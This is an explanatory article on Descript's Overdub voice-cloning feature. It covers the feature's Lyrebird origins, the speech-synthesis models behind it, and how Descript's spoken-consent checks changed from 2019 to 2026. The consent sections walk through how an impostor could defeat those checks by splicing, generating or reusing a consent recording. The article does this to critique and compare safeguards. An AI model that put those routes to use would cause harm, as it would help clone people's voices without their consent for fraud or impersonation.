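# Descript's Overdub voice cloning and its spoken-consent requirement

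## From Lyrebird to Descript's AI Voices

Overdub is a feature of Descript, a program for editing audio and video, that generates speech in a user's own voice from typed text. Suppose a podcaster says 1967 in a recording but means 1976. She can select the wrong year in Descript's transcript of the recording, type the right one, and hear the correction in her own voice. The company, also called Descript, introduced Overdub in September 2019 and has since dropped the name. As of 2026, it calls a user's cloned voice a custom AI Speaker. According to Descript's help page *Create a custom voice clone*, users must read a set consent statement aloud before getting one.

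Overdub adds voice cloning to Descript's existing method of editing audio through a transcript. In a conventional audio editor, a recording appears as a waveform, and removing a single "um" means finding it, cutting it and listening again to check the cut. Poynter (2019), the journalism institute, recommended Descript to reporters as a way to avoid this work. The program transcribes the recording and links each word to its place in the audio, so deleting a word from the transcript also deletes the sound. But this method can only rearrange or remove recorded words. To correct a misstated number, a podcaster still had to record the right one and splice it in, as Voicebot explained in *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding* (2019).

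The missing words come from a voice clone, a model or stored voice profile that lets software speak any typed text in a particular person's voice. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, assistants such as Siri and Alexa in 2017 still joined up words and phrases from one speaker's prerecorded files, and a second voice required a new set of recordings. A cloning system instead starts with a neural network (software that finds patterns in examples) trained on many people's speech and the matching text. The network learns what voices have in common, such as how written words map to sounds, so a short sample from a new speaker only has to supply what is particular to that person.

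### Lyrebird

The cloning technology came from Lyrebird, a startup that Alexandre de Brébisson, Kundan Kumar and Jose Sotelo launched in Montreal in 2017. All three were PhD students under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at MILA, a machine-learning institute, according to Descript's acquisition announcement (Descript, 2019). The lyrebird is an Australian bird that mimics other species, chainsaws and camera shutters.

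Lyrebird's public demonstrations were online by 24 April 2017, the date of The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice* (2017). They imitated the voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and in one clip the imitated voices discussed the startup itself. "They can make us say anything now, really anything," the imitation Trump said, according to a transcription by the security company Sophos. Lyrebird worked from a one-minute sample of each politician's voice and needed nothing else from them, including their cooperation.

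The clips were not very good by later standards. Sophos thought the fake Trump sounded like the real one with his mouth full of muffin. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the startup, told Scientific American that he heard a buzz and a faint robotic quality, and that the voices lacked the breaths and lip smacks of real conversation. He expected convincing real-time imitation to take a few more years. De Brébisson agreed that more audio would help, but said one minute was "enough to capture a lot of the voice 'DNA.'" He also said Lyrebird could generate thousands of sentences in a second, much faster than WaveNet, the speech system that Google's DeepMind had presented the year before.

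Lyrebird's founders acknowledged on an ethics page, which Sophos quoted at length, that their software could be misused. They noted that courts in many countries treat voice recordings as strong evidence, and that their software put that evidence in doubt. They listed fraud, identity theft and misleading diplomats as possible results. Their answer was to release the technology to everyone. They argued that people would trust recordings less readily once they knew that anyone's voice could be copied.

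The argument is partly right, because a forgery does the most harm among people who do not know forgery is possible, and keeping one startup's software private would not have kept the technique private for long. But general awareness is not enough for a listener to tell whether a particular call or clip is genuine. Baumann thought experts would probably still be able to detect tampering, but said, "I'm not saying that everybody will check." The security technologist Bruce Schneier told the same magazine that there was no way to prevent people from using such technology for fraudulent audio. The 2017 statement, as Sophos quoted it, also left out the person whose voice is copied and did not require their consent.

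Besides giving a warning, the founders planned to sell an API that other companies' programs could call on, with the first samples free and a charge by volume after that. They suggested using it for audiobooks, video games, personal assistants and speech for people with disabilities. Lyrebird raised $120,000 by joining the startup programme Y Combinator in 2017. Voicebot reported that by the time of the acquisition, the company was best known for an online demonstration in which visitors spoke a number of phrases and received a synthetic version of their own voice. This demonstration was closer to Overdub than the earlier imitations of politicians were.

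### Descript and the acquisition

Descript began inside Detour, a maker of audio guides for walks that Andrew Mason started after co-founding the discount-voucher business Groupon and running it until 2013. The guides required a lot of audio editing, and the standard programs, which came from music production, took considerable skill to use. According to Dhawan and Maini (2023) in *Descript*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, Mason's team concluded that editing text would be quicker than editing waveforms, and that automatic transcription had become good enough to allow it. They worked on the tool for two and a half years before Mason spun it off in 2017, with $5 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The audio equipment maker Bose bought Detour. Dhawan and Maini date the sale to 2017, but TechCrunch's *Andrew Mason’s Descript snags $15M* (2019), written much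 closer to the time, dates it to 2018.

On 18 September 2019 Mason announced that Descript had merged with Lyrebird, was releasing a multitrack podcast studio, and was opening Overdub to a closed beta for selected users. Descript had also just completed a $15 million funding round with Andreessen Horowitz and Redpoint. Mason presented the two companies as complementary, since Descript let people delete audio by deleting text and Lyrebird would let them add audio by typing it. He expected Overdub to produce "a simultaneous feeling of wonder and dread" in anyone trying it for the first time, and promised that users could clone only their own voices. That promise was a big change for the Lyrebird team, which had introduced itself with an unauthorised imitation of Trump's voice.

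The $15 million is what investors put into Descript, but it has sometimes been mistaken for the price Descript paid for Lyrebird. Fireball Cybersecurity's *Andrew Mason bought Lyrebird for $15 million* (2019) has this mistake in its headline, although the text correctly describes the money as funding. The companies did not disclose the terms of the acquisition, as Voicebot noted on the day. The only public figure for Lyrebird's value is a $1.71 million valuation that the data company PitchBook recorded in 2017, two years too early to establish the sale price.

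Lyrebird became Descript's AI research division, Digital Trends reported at the launch. In 2023, Descript recalled that people at the time imagined synthetic versions of themselves reading books to their children, but the company looked for something "more practical, boring" and settled on changing words in a recording. Descript's current AI voices page says the company introduced AI voices in 2018, but Mason announced the Lyrebird merger and the Overdub beta a year later.

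### From a paid feature to every account

Overdub left beta in July 2020. Descript included it in a new subscription, Descript Pro, as Statt reported in *Podcast editor Descript adds new pro tier* for The Verge. The cheaper Creator plan did not include it. Descript now advertised the feature for quick corrections and for creating "entire messages" in the user's own voice. The second use went well beyond correcting a recording, since users could generate a whole message without recording it first.

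Descript next made a trial version available on Free and Creator accounts, where a cloned voice had a vocabulary of 1,000 common words, while Pro accounts kept an unlimited vocabulary. In *Overdub*, the release note for the change, Diao left users to find out what would happen if they typed any other word. A thousand common words would cover a good deal of small talk, but presumably few of the surnames, places and technical terms that podcasters get wrong, so the trial version was more of a sample than a working tool. Descript also stopped limiting the number of voices per user, so someone who recorded sometimes in a studio and sometimes over Zoom could keep a clone for each.

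That release note is about five years older than the July 2026 date it now carries on Descript's website, which could lead readers to take the 1,000-word limit for a current rule. In the note, Diao describes Studio Sound, Descript's noise-reduction tool, as still in early access. Diao (2021) announced in *New in Descript* on 5 October 2021 that Studio Sound was leaving beta, so the extension to all plans came shortly before then, probably in September 2021.

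The October update also brought Overdub 3.0, a new model that removed a "wobbliness" present in many cloned voices since launch. Users could now build a voice from recordings they already had in Descript instead of reading from a script for 10 to 30 minutes. A month later, Descript adjusted the model again to remove a "metallic" sound, according to the version history in Softpedia's *What's new in Descript 89.0.0* (2024).

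### From Overdub to AI Speaker

The name changed gradually over several years, starting in the autumn of 2023, when Descript announced "new AI voices" and contrasted them with "the old Overdub". Descript promised more features over the next 8 to 10 weeks, before the end of the year, and said GPT had arrived about a year earlier, which puts the launch at around October 2023.

Descript changed the product more than its name. In *A major advancement in speed & quality of AI speech*, the company said that a new voice needed about 30 seconds of audio, down from more than ten minutes, and that verification took less than one minute, down from as long as 24 hours. It also said that Overdub now used the surrounding audio when replacing a word, so that the new word would match the recording on either side.

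Some users disliked the results of the shorter training. In *Bring back classic Overdub / Allow more training for AI Voice*, a thread on Descript's feedback site, Loague reported making one clone from 30 minutes of script and another by the quick method, and found the first "FAR superior". Others complained that the short script produced a voice that was flat or did not sound like them at all. Such threads attract unhappy users, so the complaints do not show how common the problem was, but they are consistent with de Brébisson's 2017 remark that a minute of audio captures a lot and more audio captures more. Descript nevertheless kept using short samples. In the spring of 2025, it announced better sound for all users' custom voices and, in *Release Version 114*, said it would remove voices made with its oldest models.

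"Overdub" remained the name of one tool within the larger set. Descript's *How to create AI Speakers and use them in your workflow*, for a training event on 29 February 2024, listed three tools: Overdub for correcting mistakes by typing, text-to-speech for creating new audio, and Regenerate for repairing damaged or awkward passages. Descript had introduced Regenerate in 2023 to produce a cleaner version of the same words.

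Then Descript merged Overdub into Regenerate. "The term Overdub is going away," the company wrote in Descript's *Release Version 103*, because many users found it confusing. In sound production, overdubbing had long meant recording a new layer on top of an existing one, which is nearly the opposite of fixing a line without a microphone. The function stayed the same, and users still had to provide voice authorisation for a speaker to change that speaker's words. The change probably dates from about November 2024, since Version 89 came out in early May of that year and Descript normally released a new version every two weeks.

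"AI Voices" is a heading for the whole family of tools, though people often give it as the name of Overdub's successor. In its 2026 glossary, Descript treats "Overdub" as an old term that users may still type into a help box, and matches it to a current term depending on what they want to do. Changing a recorded word is now Regenerate, which for this purpose works only in English. Typing text for a cloned voice to speak is text-to-speech, and the voice is an AI Speaker, either a custom clone or one of Descript's stock voices. However, the introduction that Descript added to its old release note in 2026 still calls the cloning feature Overdub.

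By then Lyrebird's technology was no longer the only source of Descript's AI voices. Descript still advertises a "home-grown AI model", but users can also choose models from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic speech. One of the unhappy customers in the feedback thread had suggested such a partnership. According to Descript's *AI Speakers overview*, subscribers on its newer plans can use written tags to steer an ElevenLabs voice's delivery.

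## How Overdub turns typed text into a person's voice

Speech generators like the one behind the first Overdub convert typed text into a sequence of speech sounds, predict a chart of those sounds in a particular person's voice, and then turn the chart into audio.

The software first has to work out how to pronounce each word, which English spelling doesn't always make clear. "Bow" is pronounced one way when it means a knot and another when it means bending forward, so the software has to use the rest of the sentence to choose. It then represents the sentence as phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up a language. Even a correct list of phonemes doesn't fully determine how the sentence should sound. Descript's *How speech synthesis technology makes your life easier* explains that a phoneme changes with its context, and that people vary their pitch and pace with what they are saying.

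In the second step, a neural network predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time. The network either trains on recordings of the speaker or receives information about her voice as an extra input, so the predicted sounds have her pitch and tone.

A spectrogram is much coarser than audio. Digital speech usually takes at least 16,000 numbers, or samples, per second, while the spectrograms in the Lyrebird team's 2019 work had one column for every 256 samples, or about 60 columns per second at that rate. This makes a spectrogram easier to predict, but it leaves out detail, so many different waveforms fit the same spectrogram. The vocoder, which performs the third step, has to produce one that sounds natural.

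### Char2Wav and MelGAN

Two of Lyrebird's founders, Jose Sotelo and Kundan Kumar, helped design an early system of this kind in 2017. Older speech generators needed specialists to define linguistic features for each language, such as syllables and phrases. *Char2Wav* (Sotelo, Mehri and colleagues, 2017) instead trained neural networks to learn the whole conversion from text to sound. One network, the reader, takes in letters or phonemes and produces a compact description of the sound, frame by frame. It keeps its place in the text with a mechanism called attention, which computes the position and width of a weighted window over the text at each frame so that the reader draws mainly on the letters inside. A second network, SampleRNN, is the vocoder.

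Char2Wav used features from an existing signal-processing vocoder as its compact description, and only a later version used spectrograms. Sotelo and colleagues published samples in English and Spanish that show the method worked, but they published no listening scores to measure how well.

SampleRNN generates each audio sample from the ones before it, which is slow. DeepMind's WaveNet works the same way. In a later benchmark by the Lyrebird team, it produced about 79 samples per second on a graphics card. At that rate, one second of speech takes more than three minutes to generate.

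*MelGAN* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) removed the bottleneck with a vocoder that generates audio samples in parallel. The vocoder is a generative adversarial network, in which two kinds of network train against each other. The generator takes a mel-spectrogram (a spectrogram with frequencies spaced to roughly match human hearing) and stretches it in four stages, by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2, until there is one value for each audio sample. The discriminators learn to tell real recordings from the generator's output, and the generator learns to make this harder.

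MelGAN has three discriminators with the same structure. One receives the audio at its full rate, and the others at half and a quarter of that rate. The lower-rate versions contain no high frequencies, so their discriminators must rely on lower ones. The full-rate discriminator can also pick up hiss and other fine detail. With only one discriminator, the audio sounded metallic, especially in breaths, and on one internal dataset the model skipped some words. Listeners' average score fell only from 3.09 to 2.93 out of 5, with overlapping margins of error.

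A real-or-fake score tells the generator little about what to change. The team therefore added a feature-matching loss, which compares each discriminator's internal responses to a real recording and to the generated version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FM}(G, D_k) = \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N_i}\left\lVert D_k^{(i)}(x) - D_k^{(i)}(G(s))\right\rVert_1\right]$$

Here *x* is the recording, *s* is its spectrogram and *G(s)* is the audio that the generator makes from it. $D_k^{(i)}$ is the output of layer *i* of discriminator *k*, *T* is the number of layers, and $N_i$ is the number of units in a layer. The formula adds up the absolute differences layer by layer and averages them over the training data. The generator's full objective adds this loss for all three discriminators, multiplied by 10, to the real-or-fake term. When the team added a direct comparison of the two waveforms, the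 sound became metallic and the score dropped to 2.59.

For the main test, the team trained MelGAN for longer. Listeners from a pool of 200 English speakers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wore headphones and each rated 15 clips from 1 to 5 without knowing the source.

| Vocoder | Listening score | Samples per second, ordinary processor | Samples per second, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 4.05 | 63 | 79 |
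| WaveGlow | 4.11 | 1,580 | 223,000 |
| MelGAN | 3.61 | 51,900 | 2,500,000 |
| Original recording | 4.52 | – | – |

Kumar and colleagues called MelGAN comparable in quality to the other two, but that overstates its quality, since it scored almost half a point lower. Its advantage was speed, as it was the only neural vocoder they timed that could generate speech in real time on an ordinary processor.

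The team's test of MelGAN on voices it had never processed mattered more for cloning. After training on about ten hours of speech from each of six people, MelGAN scored 3.49 on voices from a public dataset, against 4.19 for the original recordings. So one vocoder could serve every customer, and only the spectrogram step needed information about the individual voice.

The paper also describes combining MelGAN with Text2mel, an improved Char2Wav that predicts spectrograms from phonemes. The combination scored 3.72, against 4.46 for real speech. The paper then directs readers to Descript's Overdub page for a speech correction application "created based on" the same pipeline. This is good confirmation of the link to Overdub for the 2019 beta, although it does not establish that the beta ran the exact models in the paper. The evidence for later versions is less specific. An older Descript product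 page credits only "Lyrebird AI", so for those versions the two papers are evidence only of the team's methods.

### Fitting a new word into an old sentence

A clone that reads out a whole new sentence only has to sound like the right person, but a replacement word also has to match the real recording on either side of it. Suppose the podcaster who said "1967" was talking fast, with her voice rising, in a kitchen with a humming fridge. A calm "1976" without the hum would stand out even if the voice were perfect.

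Lyrebird co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson described the team's work on this in Descript's *How Imputations Work*. His Descript author page dates the article to 16 September 2019, two days before the launch. The team called the task text-informed speech inpainting. The software receives the new words, along with the audio and text before and after the edit, and must generate the missing audio.

The obvious way to insert new words is to run an ordinary speech model over the recording up to the edit, so that its internal state reflects the speaker's voice and intonation, and then have it continue with the new words. The start of the edit then sounds smooth, but the end often does not, because the model has no access to the audio that follows. It may leave too long or too short a silence, or produce a pop where the new speech meets the rest of the recording. It can also carry a cheerful tone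 into a sentence that ends sadly.

The team tried two remedies:

- **Two decoders.** One generates audio forwards from the left edge and the other backwards from the right edge, in alternating steps, until they meet. This moves the difficult join to the middle of the new audio. To make it smooth, the team fed each decoder the other's state at every step, along with a summary of the speaking style on both sides.
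- **Separate timing.** One network predicts how long each phoneme should last, using the audio on both sides, and a second network generates the sound to fit those lengths.

De Brébisson reported very good fidelity and intonation from the second design, with no significant glitches at the edges, but gave no listening scores. He did not say which design Overdub used. When Descript announced in 2023 that Overdub "now" used the surrounding audio, it did not explain how this differed from the 2019 designs, which already used it.

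More is public about the current system, Audio Regenerate, which handles word-level edits in Descript. According to Descript's *Can you hear the edit?*, a codec first compresses the recording into a few dozen sets of numbers per second, called latent frames. The software puts random noise in place of the frames being edited. A second network then removes the noise in a handful of steps, using the new transcript and the untouched frames on either side as a guide. Because this network fills the whole gap at once, it has no left-to-right bias. The codec then turns the result back into sound. It also stores loudness separately from the rest of the sound, which helps the new word match the volume of the surrounding audio.

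The model copies the speaker's voice from five or six seconds of neighbouring audio, along with the background noise and echo, so the podcaster's "1976" should have the same fridge noise behind it. Xingzhe He and colleagues write in *The research behind Descript's seamless video edits* that it replaced a slower, less expressive model. Visitors to Descript's research site can try to spot the edits in sample clips, but the company gives no listening scores there either.

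Audio Regenerate needs no model of the individual speaker, so changing a recorded word no longer technically requires a stored voice clone. Descript's product rules still require authorisation for such edits.

### From half an hour of script to one statement

Descript told early Overdub users to record themselves reading a consent statement and then at least 10 minutes of its training script, preferably 30. It told them to expect the finished voice in 2 to 24 hours.

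From 2021, users could instead supply existing recordings and read only a brief "Voice ID" statement. Diao recommended audio from the podcast or project in which they meant to use the voice. The large reduction in the audio needed came with the 2023 model, which required about 30 seconds; the 2021 option may not have reduced it. By 2026, users made a clone by recording or uploading the consent statement, with no separate training recording.

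Cloning a voice takes little speech from the customer, mainly because developers now do most of the training beforehand. Rithesh Kumar, a co-lead author of MelGAN who later headed Overdub research, said in Descript's article on speech synthesis that the company trained very large networks on speech from "hundreds, even thousands of people". According to the article, machine-learning systems can then clone a new voice from only a few sentences.

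A developer can use those sentences in two ways. One is to retrain part of the network on the new voice, which takes time and benefits from more audio. The other is to leave the network unchanged and give it a short recording as input each time it generates speech. Atlassian's *Speech Editing at Loom* describes a system of the second kind for Loom, its video-recording product. The developers train the model by hiding parts of many recordings and having it reconstruct them from the remaining audio. The model learns to continue a voice from a short sample, so it can serve all users without training on each one.

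Audio Regenerate works on the same principle. The 2023 model may have too, since it produced a voice so quickly. However, Descript did not describe the model's design, and it attributed the earlier wait of up to 24 hours to verification.

Anything a short sample leaves out has to come from the patterns of other speakers. Thirty seconds is enough for the general sound of a voice, but it may contain no questions, no laughter and few of the words that the person pronounces unusually.

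### ElevenLabs and what remains of Lyrebird

Descript now uses models from another company, ElevenLabs, to speak typed text. Descript's *New in Labs* announced the addition of ElevenLabs v3, then still a test version. The announcement is undated, but it also introduces Nano Banana, an image model that Google released in August 2025, so it probably appeared within weeks of that release. In Descript's *Voice clone from ElevenLabs.io*, staff replied to a feature request that "our voice clone model now uses ElevenLabs" and mentioned v3 as a further improvement, so an earlier ElevenLabs model may already have been in place. The switch may have begun in February 2025, when Descript gave Business and Enterprise customers better custom voices without naming a supplier.

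As of late 2026, Descript offers three models for typed speech, Multilingual v2, v3 and v4, all from ElevenLabs. The model a user chooses applies to all their custom clones. When v4 arrived in autumn 2026, Descript wrote in its *Changelog* that new lines typed in a user's AI voice "keep your accent now". But Descript also warns on its help page that cloning relies on US English pronunciation and may not preserve accents, and it suggests trying all three models to find the closest match. In longer scripts, the voice can also change between paragraphs in tone, volume, accent or even apparent speaker.

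Users who get a poor clone have to record the consent statement again and make a new clone, because they cannot correct the old one by adding more samples. A person who wants both a casual and a formal voice needs two clones. Descript advises reading the statement in the style the clone should have, though most people would presumably read a consent form in a flat voice.

Descript still uses its own models to change recorded words. Audio Regenerate comes from the research group that began as Lyrebird, and Sotelo co-wrote the 2026 paper on how it handles loudness. But Audio Regenerate's design is new, and Descript has not said that any part of the 2019 pipeline remains in it. Descript told anyone still using a voice made with its "very old models" to create a new one by 30 June 2025.

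## How Descript records and checks consent

Since 2019, Descript has asked people to read something aloud before it clones their voices. The company has changed the text several times and has also changed how it uses the recording.

Suppose a former colleague of the podcaster wants to clone her voice without asking her. He has hours of her published episodes to work with. Whether a consent check stops him depends on which of these questions it answers:

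- Did someone speak the required words?
- Is the person speaking those words the person whose voice Descript will clone?
- Was the speech live, or did it come from played-back or generated audio?
- Who is the speaker?

Passing one check on a consent recording does not settle the others. Software can transcribe the statement and confirm every word without establishing whose voice it is. The recording can match the voice to be cloned because someone faked both. Even if the speaker is live and the voice matches, the speaker could still be anyone, because a voice match does not establish a person's name.

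### Randomly generated sentences, 2019

At the launch in September 2019, Descript told users that they would train a voice by reading randomly generated sentences. Andrew Mason credited the Lyrebird team with the idea, which was meant to stop people from making clones from existing recordings. The former colleague could not use old episodes of the podcast, because they would not contain the sentences the software had just generated.

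The recorded sentences also served as the training audio, so the clone was of the reader's own voice. In its ethics statement, which Poynter quoted that October, Descript said the process depended on "real-time verbal feedback". This presumably meant that software compared the user's words with the text on the screen as she read.

Random sentences don't state consent, but Descript could infer it from the speaker's cooperation, because someone who reads a long series of odd sentences into a voice-cloning program probably knows what the program is for. The inference is weaker if someone else is holding the microphone and has told the speaker that it is a sound check.

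### A consent statement and a training script, 2020

By July 2020, when Overdub reached Pro subscribers, users were reading a short legal disclaimer followed by as much of *The Wizard of Oz* as they could manage, according to Podnews' *Descript adds Overdub, automated editing, and more*. Podnews read for ten minutes and had a working voice four hours later.

An undated training page from Descript has the same two parts and gives the wording of a consent statement. The speaker calls herself "the owner of the voice you are listening to right now" and agrees to a clone based on the audio in the project. She also acknowledges that the account's owner, and anyone the owner shares access with, will be able to generate speech that sounds like her. The wording allows the speaker and the account owner to be different people. The statement does not include the speaker's name.

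This version recorded an explicit agreement, but people could now know the text in advance. *The Wizard of Oz* is out of copyright and many people have recorded it, so an audiobook narrator might already have recorded the training script. An impostor would presumably have to trick most other people into recording it, as Input's *Descript's Overdub feature lets you make a deepfake of your own voice* pointed out. The impostor could then try reading the consent statement himself, and Descript would notice only if it compared his voice with the one in the training recording. Descript's instructions for this version don't mention such a comparison.

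### The Voice ID and existing audio, 2021

In 2021, Diao announced that Descript users could upload existing audio, which removed the barrier that the random sentences had provided. A podcaster could now train a voice on her old episodes, as long as she also read the Voice ID.

In the Voice ID, the speaker gave her name, verified that she was "currently speaking", and asked for an Overdub version of her voice. In its instructions, Descript then promised to "filter out any other voices that don't match your Voice ID". This is speaker matching, which compares two recordings to judge whether the same person is speaking in both. It also helped to exclude the co-hosts and guests usually heard in podcast recordings. Descript did not say how close a match had to be. A strict threshold would reject some genuine speakers who had changed microphones, while a loose one might accept a sibling or a good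 mimic.

The instructions include no step for checking the speaker's name, and the claim to be "currently speaking" doesn't prove that the person is speaking live, because a recording can contain those words too.

Some recorded statements did fail, at least for the user who started *Remote Overdubbing*, a thread on Descript's feedback site. Two remote clients sent the user's team 30 minutes of script and a separate recording of their consent. The team played the consent when Descript asked for it, but Descript never produced either voice, even though the recordings were clear and the voices matched. The clients had to log in to the team's account and record there. Descript may have detected the playback, or the loudspeaker may have changed the voices too much for a match. The fault could also have had nothing to do with consent.

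### One short statement, 2026

Descript later switched to a statement that serves as both the consent and the voice sample. By June 2024, it was using transcription to check that users had spoken the required text, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. Descript did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. In March 2025, IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* reported that users had to record themselves reading a consent statement.

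The text on Descript's help site in August 2026 is 63 words long and takes about 25 seconds to read. The speaker says she wants "an artificial version of my voice" to create speech that sounds like her. She adds that she is training the voice by reading the next few lines, which describe the Earth as "a big blue ball spinning in space", with its mountains, oceans, forests and cities. Those lines give the software more speech to copy.

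Users can record the statement in the program or upload a recording. Descript's *Create a voice clone*, from late 2026, recommends uploading for a clone of someone else, or of someone who cannot record directly in Descript. Users had asked for this remote option in the feedback thread. Anyone acting for the speaker must have the speaker's recorded authorisation.

The wording is a poor fit when a guest reads the statement for a producer, because the guest asks for a voice "that I can use" but the producer will use it. The older consent statement was clearer because it specified that the account's owner and others could generate speech in the speaker's voice.

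The statement must be in English even if the clone will speak another language. A Spanish speaker could therefore sound out the words without understanding what she was agreeing to. Microsoft's personal voice service also requires a spoken statement, but Microsoft provides the text in many languages and requires the statement to be in the same language as the training audio.

Descript also prohibits cloning the voices of people who have died, do not consent or cannot record the statement, as well as voices from AI or other artificial sources. A family cannot authorise a clone of a dead relative's voice, and a woman who has lost her speech to illness cannot have one made from old home videos, even if she can consent in writing. Lyrebird's founders had suggested using their technology to provide speech for people with disabilities, but the recording requirement excludes some of the people who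 could benefit most.

Of these rules, only the ban on artificial audio concerns liveness. Descript does not explain how it enforces the ban. Uploads make enforcement harder because the company receives only a file and must judge from the sound whether a person spoke the words. Recording through a microphone would not guarantee a live speaker either, since Proof News had already got generated speech past the check that way.

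| Version | Right words? | Same speaker as the clone? | Live speech? | Speaker's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences, 2019 | Probably, through "real-time verbal feedback" | Yes, the sentences were the sample | Partly, since old recordings would not contain them | No |
| Consent statement and script, 2020 | No check described | No comparison described | No | No |
| Voice ID and existing audio, 2021 | No check described | Yes, through a filter for other voices | Speaker's word only | Speaker's word only |
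| Single statement, 2026 | Transcription, as of 2024 | Yes, the statement is the sample | A rule, but no check described | No |

Descript has done least to establish who the speaker is. The Voice ID attached a name to the recording, but the 2026 statement does not. A Descript account adds little evidence of identity, because Consumer Reports found in 2025 that opening one took only a name and an email address, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*.

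### Human review

In its *Terms of Service* (2025), last updated that February, Descript also reserves the right to let employees and contractors listen to samples of training audio and generated speech. The contractors include workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Descript says the listening is for testing voice quality and monitoring for misuse.

This permits listening to samples, but Descript does not promise that anyone will review a particular clone before its first use. In August 2026, Descript told users that a new voice was typically ready within minutes, which leaves little time for a person to review it. The earlier wait of up to 24 hours is consistent with human review, but Descript did not say whether people did the checking.

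### One recording or two

If the consent statement is the only sample, Descript clones the voice that reads it. If the former colleague reads the 2026 statement himself, he will get a clone of his own voice. To clone the podcaster's voice, he has to submit a statement in her voice, by tricking her into reading it, splicing it together from her episodes or generating it with another program. In that case, Descript doesn't need speaker matching to prevent the simple version of the fraud, in which one person consents and another person's voice is cloned.

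With a separate sample, that simple version becomes possible, because he could read the Voice ID in his own voice and upload her episodes as the training audio. A working filter would discard her voice as a mismatch and leave him with no training audio. If the filter fails, Descript has a consent recording that looks valid but comes from the wrong person.

Using one recording therefore removes a check that could go wrong. It also limits what the consent recording can prove, because Descript has nothing independent to compare it with. A generated statement in the podcaster's voice will match a clone made from that statement. To learn more, Descript would need a recording it already knew was hers or some other proof of identity.

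Descript's terms allow a weaker check than spoken consent. A user can create a voice by having the speaker read the consent statement "or in some cases by submitting voice recordings" of the speaker. Descript does not specify which cases. A user who submits recordings instead promises that the speaker has authorised both the recordings and the clone, which is known as self-attestation. The 2026 help pages are stricter and require the speaker's recorded authorisation for every clone.

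### Fixed wording and new wording

Because the text is fixed, the former colleague can look up the 2026 statement on Descript's help site and assemble a recording before he opens the program. He might also obtain a recording that the podcaster made for somebody else. The statement names Descript but not the speaker, date, account or project, so a recording she made for one client's video would sound equally valid as consent on any other account.

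Microsoft's statement also has fixed wording, but with blanks for the speaker's name and the company that will use the voice, so someone who found the recording could not easily pass it off as consent to a different company. Microsoft also compares the recorded statement with the training audio to verify that the same person is speaking in both.

In *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, proposed giving speakers a new text to read in every session. It calls this design a voice consent gate and provides a working demonstration. A language model writes two short sentences. In one, the speaker consents and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday subject, such as the weather or coffee, and adds a wider range of vowels and consonants. The speaker reads both aloud, and speech-recognition software compares the spoken words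 with the text. If they match, the system uses the same recording to clone the voice.

Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone and refusing uploads, because an uploaded file could be an older recording that someone has altered. If each session also uses new sentences, an old consent recording is useless. Splicing becomes much harder too, since the former colleague learns the words only when the session begins, and her episodes may not contain them. The gate resembles the Lyrebird team's 2019 method but adds an explicit agreement.

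New wording does little to stop someone who has another voice-cloning tool, because that tool can speak unfamiliar sentences just as easily. Hugging Face acknowledges this weakness. The former colleague could type the new sentences into the other tool and play the result into the microphone, which might take him a minute. Convincing cloning tools were much harder to get in 2019, so random sentences were probably a better barrier then than they would be now.

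Hugging Face mentions that the gate could also compare numerical summaries of the voices, look for evidence of where the audio came from, and use metadata from the live recording. Comparing voices would help if the gate accepted other files as the sample, a variant Hugging Face also describes. But a good clone might pass this comparison, so evidence of the audio's origin seems more useful against generated speech.

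A fixed text has the advantage that producers can record consent in advance. In the feedback thread, Conor Brown, whose team films interviews and case studies across Europe, wanted to record the consent speech during the interview, but could only hope that Descript would not change the wording before editing began. A one-time text sent to the guest by link would take more planning but still allow remote consent. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, Consumer Reports has recommended that companies require unique consent statements.

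### From "your own voice" to an authorised voice

"Rest assured, you can only use Overdub on your own voice," Mason wrote in the 2019 launch post, and the ethics statement at the time made the same promise. In an interview about the launch, however, he also allowed for edits made with the permission of the voice's owner, according to *Descript podcast studio launch editor overdub ai features pricing release date*, The Verge Today's repost of an article from The Verge.

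Descript's terms included the exception by November 2020. In the podcast episode *Descript Terms of Service* (2020), a cloned voice reads the terms aloud, including a clause requiring users to have the consent of any "third-party Consenting Speakers". The 2025 terms define a Consenting Speaker as someone who has given permission to both the user and Descript.

Descript's current ethics statement reflects the change. The company now promises that customers can create only models "authorized by the voice's owner". It has also replaced "real-time verbal feedback" with "verbal consent verification", which is more accurate now that users can upload a recording made earlier. Descript repeats the old promise in a summary it later added to its launch post, calling the own-voice rule "a deliberate limit rather than a technical one". Its help pages contradict this by explaining how to clone someone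 else's voice.

The newer rule is more useful to a production team but harder to check. Under the old rule, Descript had to establish that the user and the speaker were the same person. Now it has to establish that the speaker has given the user permission, and a recording of the 2026 statement is only partial evidence of that. For example, a podcaster may have agreed to a clone so that her editor could fix wrong dates, but not so that he could write whole episodes for her.

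### Control after creation

Once Descript has made a clone, the account holder controls it. The clone is stored in a drive, Descript's name for a shared workspace, and works on any other drive that its creator can access. Descript's *Manage your AI Speakers* (2026) explains that the creator can also share the clone with other members, but does not mention asking the speaker again. Under the terms, only the account holder and people with shared access can generate speech with the voice, except that Descript's staff and contractors may make it speak "non-defamatory utterances" for internal quality tests.

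Descript cannot recover a deleted voice clone. Choosing "Remove voice" inside a project only detaches the clone from that project, and Descript warns that it stays in the drive. To remove it from the drive, users have to delete the clone itself. Deleting a clone would not remove audio that someone had already exported.

These controls come close to fulfilling the 2019 ethics statement for people who clone themselves. That statement, as quoted by Digital Trends, gave users "sole authority" over when and how to use their voices. A guest whose producer made the clone has less control, because the delete option is in the producer's account and the guest has to ask the producer or Descript to use it. The current ethics statement still says that people should own and control their digital voices, but it no longer includes the sentence about sole authority.

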